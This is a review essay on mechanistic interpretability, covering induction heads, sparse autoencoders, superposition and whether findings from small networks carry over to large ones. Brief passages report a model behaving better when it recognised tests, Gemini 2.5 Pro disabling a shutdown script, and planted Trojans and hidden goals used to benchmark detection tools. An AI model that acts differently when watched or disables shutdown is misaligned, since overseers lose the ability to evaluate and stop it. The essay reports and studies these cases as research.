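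Showing how much induction heads matter is harder. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with at least two layers, this ability improved sharply early in training, when induction heads appeared. One-layer models did not show this jump unless the researchers changed the design so that a single layer could do the matching. In small models, disabling the induction heads removed much of the ability.

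The researchers had no such experiment for the largest models, where other mechanisms could have developed in the same short period. They describe their overall evidence as "preliminary and indirect". Later citations are sometimes less careful. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for instance, cite the study as finding that induction heads are the main cause of in-context learning.

More recent evidence makes that doubtful, at least for learning a task from a few examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with task heads, which carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word", in 12 language models. Disabling the task heads harmed performance more than disabling the induction heads, especially in the larger models. Many task heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so the simple mechanism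 may be a step towards the more general one. Large models do contain the algorithm from the two-layer model, but it explains less of how they learn from examples than it first seemed to.

### From toy superposition to sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* used invented features, and the next step was to study a model trained on real text. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden units. The SAE they studied most closely had about 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. A human rater found the features much easier to interpret than the hidden units.

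*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers raised this feature far above its normal level, Sonnet's answers to unrelated questions mentioned the bridge. But about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

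At this scale, the method returns features that people can name and use to change a model's behaviour, but that doesn't show they are the model's own features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and warn against treating four claims as one: that an SAE recovers a known structure, that its features fit their descriptions, that the model uses those features, and that the features help with a practical task. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

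Researchers can directly check whether an SAE has found the true features only on synthetic data, where the results depend heavily on the settings. In one experiment with 128 known features, an SAE recovered 98% of them when it kept 20 features active for each input, but only 23% when it kept 50 active. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, and the SAE that reconstructs activations best may not be the one that finds the true features.

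An SAE may also split one concept among several features, or let a specialised feature absorb part of a more general one. For example, a feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because the feature for "short" already carries that information. A researcher who relied on the first feature would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the letter.

A feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In several settings, these SAEs got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. Text has its own structure, such as the difference between Arabic and English letters, and some of it remains in the activations of an untrained network. The scores therefore can't show whether a feature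 comes from that structure or from training, although other tests might.

SAE features are also only partly stable across training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that two SAEs trained from different random starts on the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features, a smaller share than in HuBERT's later layers. A feature that appears in only one SAE could still be real, since each SAE may find a different part of a very large set, but it would be wrong to treat any one SAE's features as a complete list of the model's features. A feature that recurs isn't necessarily real either, because the same training method can produce the same error twice.

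### Do the features help?

How well SAEs do on practical tasks depends on what researchers compare them with. Some early studies found that classifiers using SAE features did better than those using a model's original activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues point to later work by Kantamneni and others, which gave the comparison classifiers a better way to combine information from all the tokens in a text. Much of the SAEs' apparent advantage then disappeared. If researchers already know which property to look for and have labelled examples, an ordinary probe is often a better choice.

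The same is true of controlling a model. In CLaS-Bench, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. One method took the average difference between activations for different languages and added it to the model's activations. It scored 84.5, while a version that used SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap. SAEs can still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows in advance which property to look for.

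A successful intervention doesn't settle whether the model normally uses a feature either. Part of the difficulty is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. If a researcher changes a feature and inserts the new reconstruction, the model also loses whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the output may change for that reason alone. The remedy is to leave the original activations in place and add only the change:

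new activations = original activations + (reconstruction after the edit − reconstruction before it)

Makelov and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, showed that even a clean edit can mislead. One part of the activations may track a concept but have no effect on the output, while another part could affect the output but is normally inactive. Editing a direction that combines the two can carry a signal from the first part to the second. The answer then changes as predicted, but through a route the model never uses by itself. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment shows that the feature can affect Sonnet's answers. To show what it does in ordinary use, researchers would also have to trace which components produce and read it at its normal levels.

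SAEs also don't prove that large models use superposition, because other kinds of structure might let an SAE find readable features. Some properties seem to need more than one direction. For example, language models use circles to represent numbers, and a position on a circle takes two coordinates. An ordinary SAE may break the circle into separate features for groups of numbers.

The table sets out what transferred in each case.

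| | Representation | Algorithm | Method | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Partly: numbers lie on circles, but the periods are decimal and there is also a line for size | Not shown: nobody has isolated the rotation step, and there is evidence of rules of thumb and parallel paths | Yes: searching for periodic patterns and then intervening worked in GPT-J | Partly: similar tasks can lead to similar representations, but not to identical circuits |
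| Induction heads | Yes, for repeated text: the heads use information about the preceding token | Yes, for continuing repeated text | Yes: repeated random tokens identify the heads in large models | Partly: they contribute to in-context learning, but task heads matter more for learning from a few examples |
| Superposition | Unknown: there is no list of true features to compare with | Does not apply: superposition describes storage, not a calculation | Partly: SAEs find readable features in commercial models, but the features vary between runs and often do no better than simpler tools | Plausible, but not proven |

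## The objection that small domains do not carry over

A speech model can have a real feature for /k/ that teaches us little about a model that writes software. People who object to small domains on these grounds may be claiming that researchers pick tasks that suit their methods, that small domains lack the behaviours that matter, that mechanisms differ from one network to the next, or that the effort would be better spent on large models. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

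### Choosing tasks that work

Stephen Casper of MIT, who published one of the puzzle networks described earlier, criticises toy problems in a series of blog posts that he discussed on a podcast with Filan (2023). He complains that researchers rarely explain in their papers why they chose a task. If they try several tasks and publish the one that gave a neat result, their methods look more general than they are. He also points out that researchers could write a program for most of these tasks themselves, so they start with a good guess at the mechanism. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody can write a program for, and researchers studying those networks have no such guess.

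Researchers can also end up explaining only the easy part of a large model. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between researchers, gives rough numbers for this. Suppose we replace a language model with an explanation of it and score how well the explanation predicts text, with 0% for predicting from word frequencies alone and 100% for the original model. On a scale like this, GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, is most of the way to GPT-4, because much of predicting text is basic grammar and common phrases. One participant estimates that an explanation of GPT-4 scoring below 98% would do no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An explanation could therefore score 90% without covering any of GPT-4's improvements over GPT-3.5.

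The 98% is a rough estimate, and another participant doubts that explanations need to be that complete. He thinks GPT-4's advantage comes mostly from a few crucial places where it is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. If so, researchers could study those places directly, but they would have to look for them, and an average over ordinary text wouldn't show whether they had succeeded.

The best reply to Casper is that simple tasks have not guaranteed success. ARC could not explain its 432-weight network, and Anthropic's team expected digits to be easy but gave up on them. Both published these failures, so the successes on modular addition can't be due only to the task being simple. This offers little reassurance about harder tasks, though, since the same methods will probably fail on many of those too.

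Researchers can also reduce the room for choice by testing an explanation on everything a component does. The dialogue discusses an attention head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text. Researchers measured the head's effect across ordinary text. Their explanation accounted for 77% of the effect, but a more specific version accounted for only 30% to 40%, a gap that well-chosen examples alone would have hidden.

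### What small domains leave out

Many people study interpretability because they worry about models that deceive their users, make plans of their own or behave differently during tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda (2025) and his team at Google DeepMind, describes a model that behaved differently during tests. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

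A network that classifies digits has nothing comparable, because it cannot represent that someone is testing it. Nanda's team therefore does not recommend toy models, or even small language models like GPT-2 Small, as starting points for exploration. The team thinks researchers can too easily spend months on quirks that don't generalise. It does not rule out such projects, but wants a better justification for them than for work on current models.

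Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a more general version of this claim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They describe large models as complex systems, whose important properties appear only when many parts interact. On this view, nobody should expect to understand a large model by starting from its units, just as meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following single molecules. They add that a model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

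The comparison with the weather also supports studying small domains. Forecasters don't track molecules, but they rely on gas laws that physicists worked out in small containers. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers arguments about complexity by noting that people designed neural networks and can inspect every part of them. That should make them easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on studying. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that small networks contain the behaviours that matter.

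Some of these behaviours have small counterparts. The Sokoban network plans a route for each box and abandons routes that turn out to be blocked. Claude 3.5 Haiku also plans in a task that involves sound. In the study that traced how the model adds, Anthropic's researchers found that it often picks a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with it. In both cases researchers could tell what a good plan would look like, which made the plans easier to find.

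Researchers can also plant a behaviour that would not arise by itself. As Filan's introduction explains, Casper helped develop a benchmark that measures whether interpretability tools can find "Trojan horses" hidden in a network. Whoever plants the Trojan knows what the tools should find. We could do the same with phonemes by training a speech recogniser to write "bit" for "pit" whenever a recording contains a faint tone, then asking a second team to find out what is wrong with it. Nanda's team describes a larger version, in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one, because researchers usually add it after the network has learned everything else.

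*The Pea the Mouse and the LLM*, an essay in defence of small networks, grants that some phenomena appear only in large models. It argues that small networks are useful as laboratory instruments because researchers can check whether a network has learned a shortcut or whether the same mechanism appears in several training runs. This is a good defence of using phonemes to test methods, but the critics are right that it doesn't help anyone who hopes to learn about deception from them.

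### One task, several mechanisms

A small network and a large model may use different mechanisms even for the same task. Networks that learned the same group of reorderings used different matrices, and Huang and Rajan found different solutions among networks that performed equally well. If small networks can differ this much from each other, a mechanism found in one is weak evidence about a language model.

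Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what it would even mean for two networks to have the same circuit. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so "the third head in layer 5" means nothing in another network. Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because different arrangements of neurons can produce the same behaviour, but they still make general claims about types of cell by comparing them in several respects. Trott proposes five such respects, or axes, for neural networks:

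- **Functional:** components in both networks do the same job.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, as the paired heads in an induction circuit do in many models.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to a similar region or geometric arrangement of weights or activations.

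Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. Agreement on the other axes strengthens the case that two components are the same, and disagreement can show how the networks differ.

He tested two of the axes on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Induction circuits need a head of this kind. He used language models called Pythia in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine training runs of each size from different random starts. He gave all 36 networks the same ten English stories at 16 points in their training and calculated a score for every head:

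*R* = (*A*₂ + *A*₃ + … + *A*ₙ) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a sentence, and *A*ᵢ is the share of its attention that the head at token *i* gives to token *i* − 1. The score excludes the first token because no token precedes it. If a sentence has four tokens and a head at the second, third and fourth gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the preceding token, the head's score is 0.8.

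The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every network, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. This was less than 1% of the training text. A single curve for all 36 networks accounted for 95% of the variation in their highest scores. In larger networks, the scores started rising slightly earlier, rose faster and ended up higher. The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. In the smallest networks it tended to be layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the run, and across sizes there was little pattern beyond some tendency toward the middle layers.

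This is good evidence that a claim can generalise in one respect and fail in another, but weaker evidence of how well timing generalises. Trott reports average correlations of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The networks also come from one family that learned from the same data, so the shared timing may partly reflect how their developers trained them. Trott acknowledges that he chose an easy case and measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

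The experiment also compares small models with larger ones, all trained on ordinary text. It gives some support to people who study small language models, but because it doesn't compare a small domain with a richer one, it provides little evidence about whether findings from speech sounds apply to text.

### A phoneme claim on the five axes

The axes are useful for phonemes because using them requires splitting a vague claim into several precise ones. One claim that can be split this way, from Choi and colleagues' work, is that speech models represent voicing as a direction, so that the step from [t] to [d] also leads from [p] to [b].

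The claim has not yet met Trott's minimum on the functional axis. All three models that Choi and colleagues tested contain the voicing direction, but nobody has shown that any of them uses it. An experimenter would have to alter the direction inside each model and check whether that model's predictions change as expected for a change in voicing.

The positional version looks false, since phonetic structure was clearest in the middle of Wav2Vec 2.0 but in the last layer of HuBERT. The developmental version is untested. Testing it would require saving copies of several models during training and noting when the arithmetic starts to work in each. Testing the relational version would require finding the components that produce the voicing direction and those that read it. In English, we might expect a component that detects a preceding [s] to influence whichever components treat the p of "spit"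 as a /p/.

The configurational version has the best support, because the claim is already about geometry. Researchers can compare how sounds are arranged in two models, though they can't compare the directions directly, since the third number in HuBERT's activations doesn't correspond to the third number in WavLM's. If the direction from [t] to [d] is parallel to the direction from [p] to [b] in both models, the four sounds are organised alike, even if the directions differ between the models. A researcher could then check whether the angle between voicing and nasality is also similar.

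Trott also suggests that a mechanism is more likely to recur if it works on the same units as the model, such as tokens, and clearly helps with what the model learned to do. Induction heads meet both conditions. Phonemes don't meet the first, because these speech models process short slices of sound and phonemes are categories that linguists defined. They do meet the second, because telling /b/ from /p/ should help a model predict a hidden stretch of speech. That is a reason to expect voicing in many speech models, but no reason to expect it in a model that writes code.

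### Small networks or large ones

Neel Nanda has been on both sides of the dispute over where researchers should spend their time. He co-wrote the studies of two-layer transformers and modular addition, and he used to encourage people to work on toy language models, which learn from text as large ones do but have only one or two layers. Even then, he thought that building theories on toy models without checking those theories in real models was a serious mistake. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him, he had moved away from hoping to fully reverse-engineer AI models.

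In the December post, Nanda writes that his team is disappointed with the progress it and others have made in ambitious reverse engineering. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act in complicated environments and reason at length. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

One of its examples is an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like resistance to being switched off. The researchers investigated it without needing to look inside the network. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

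The team also criticizes its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. It spent too long reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. SAEs then did poorly on several practical tasks, but they were better at finding things nobody had been looking for. Researchers used them to discover that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that they sometimes plan ahead. Work on modular addition and handwritten digits had given researchers no reason to look for a feature that represents knowing who someone is, which is a fair argument for going directly to large models.

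Hendrycks and Hiscott would cut spending on mechanistic interpretability in general. They cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months finding the components behind one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to look for patterns across many units and use them to control a model's behaviour, without explaining how the parts produce it. Their argument applies to detailed circuit analysis in large models as much as to toy domains, so it isn't a reason to prefer one over the other.

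Defenders of small-scale work can reply that some of researchers' best ideas about large models came from it. Superposition is one, and SAEs were a response to it. Potts, who wants researchers to study problems that matter and not only toy ones, credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state space models, an alternative to transformers. Even *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends superposition as a topic that has stayed relevant for years and across kinds of network.

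Small experiments are also easy to repeat. Trott ran his 36 networks on a laptop, whereas outsiders can't get nine training runs of a leading commercial model. Anyone who wants to know how much a mechanism depends on the random starting weights has to use smaller networks.

Others object to judging research by practical tasks at all. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that such a test favours whatever improves the score, even if no one understands the network any better. A commenter on the December post adds that the most important scientific discoveries rarely had a clear application in advance. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but suspects that too many already do, because most researchers enjoy it.

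The disagreement is mostly about how to divide effort between small domains and large models, and nobody has good data on how much researchers gain from either. The right choice also depends on the question. Researchers should study Gemini to learn why it disabled a script, but they can't use Gemini alone to test whether a new method finds a network's real features, because nobody knows what Gemini's real features are. Nanda's team makes a similar distinction when it says that work on models unlike future ones mainly shows which methods work.

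### A language model with known units

Researchers could have both natural language and ground truth if they had a language model whose real features they already knew. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) try to build one in *Sparse Transformer*. They train a five-layer network on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The network represents each token with 256 numbers.

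The unusual part is the feed-forward layers. Each has 8,192 hidden units, many more than a network of this size would normally have. After the ReLU, the network keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The output of the layer is therefore

output = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*₈*v*₈

where the *a*'s are the eight remaining activations and each *v* is a fixed list of 256 numbers belonging to one unit. An SAE tries to find a short sum like this in an ordinary network, but here the researchers can read the right answer from the weights. With so many units and so few active at once, features also have less need to share.

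One unit responds to words about planning and another to loud noises. To check that the units are readable, Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 at random. A language model described each unit from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to decide which of 20 other passages activated it. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well, 67% for an equally wide network without the limit of eight, and 50% for guessing. So the limit improved readability more than the width did.

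The researchers also looked for circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With only 11 hidden units left on, the probability was still 95% of its original value. These 11 include units for the last few words, one for hunger and several that favour verbs. Switching off only those 11 reduced the probability to a fifth of the original, so other units can make up for a little of their effect. For 15 more prompts, the typical circuit had 12 units.

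These circuits are impressively small, but the design makes small circuits likely. Only 40 hidden units can be active for each token, eight in each of five layers, so a circuit for a ten-word prompt can include at most about 400. Each circuit also explains only one prediction for one prompt. The attention heads, which carry information about Jack's hunger to the end of the sentence, are the ordinary kind.

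The network is most useful for testing methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the middle layer with favorable settings, including the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. They also trained a transcoder, which is similar but predicts the layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. For each true *v*, they found the closest feature each method had learned and measured the similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. A set of 8,192 random directions would score about 0.24.

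The SAE's low score is the more informative result. The SAE reconstructed the outputs fairly accurately but mostly from the wrong parts, which nobody could have detected in a model without known features. The transcoder's advantage may be smaller in other models, because a transcoder is built much like the layer it was copying. It still scored higher than the SAE when the researchers changed its details so that the match was no longer exact, but the feed-forward layers of ordinary language models resemble a transcoder much less.

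In a second experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 units to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. Each sparse unit was represented mainly by about 20 units in the smaller layer, and each unit in the smaller layer mixed about 150 sparse units. One of these mixed units combined sparse units for parts of the body, for time expressions and for two other unrelated things. Superposition predicts this kind of mixing, and the features came from real text rather than from the researchers. But the smaller layer had to compress a set of sparse features because the researchers gave it one to copy, and it is still unknown whether ordinary models start from such a set.

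Korznikov and colleagues call their network a bridge between toy models and commercial ones, though it is much closer to the toy end. They say it learns simple patterns of grammar and storytelling but can't learn abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world, so studying it would teach us no more about deception than studying phonemes would. The researchers know exactly what each "known" unit adds to the output, but they relied on a language model to describe what the units mean, and its descriptions were wrong about one time in eight. All 35 versions they trained started from the same random seed, so they can't yet say whether a different seed would produce the same units.
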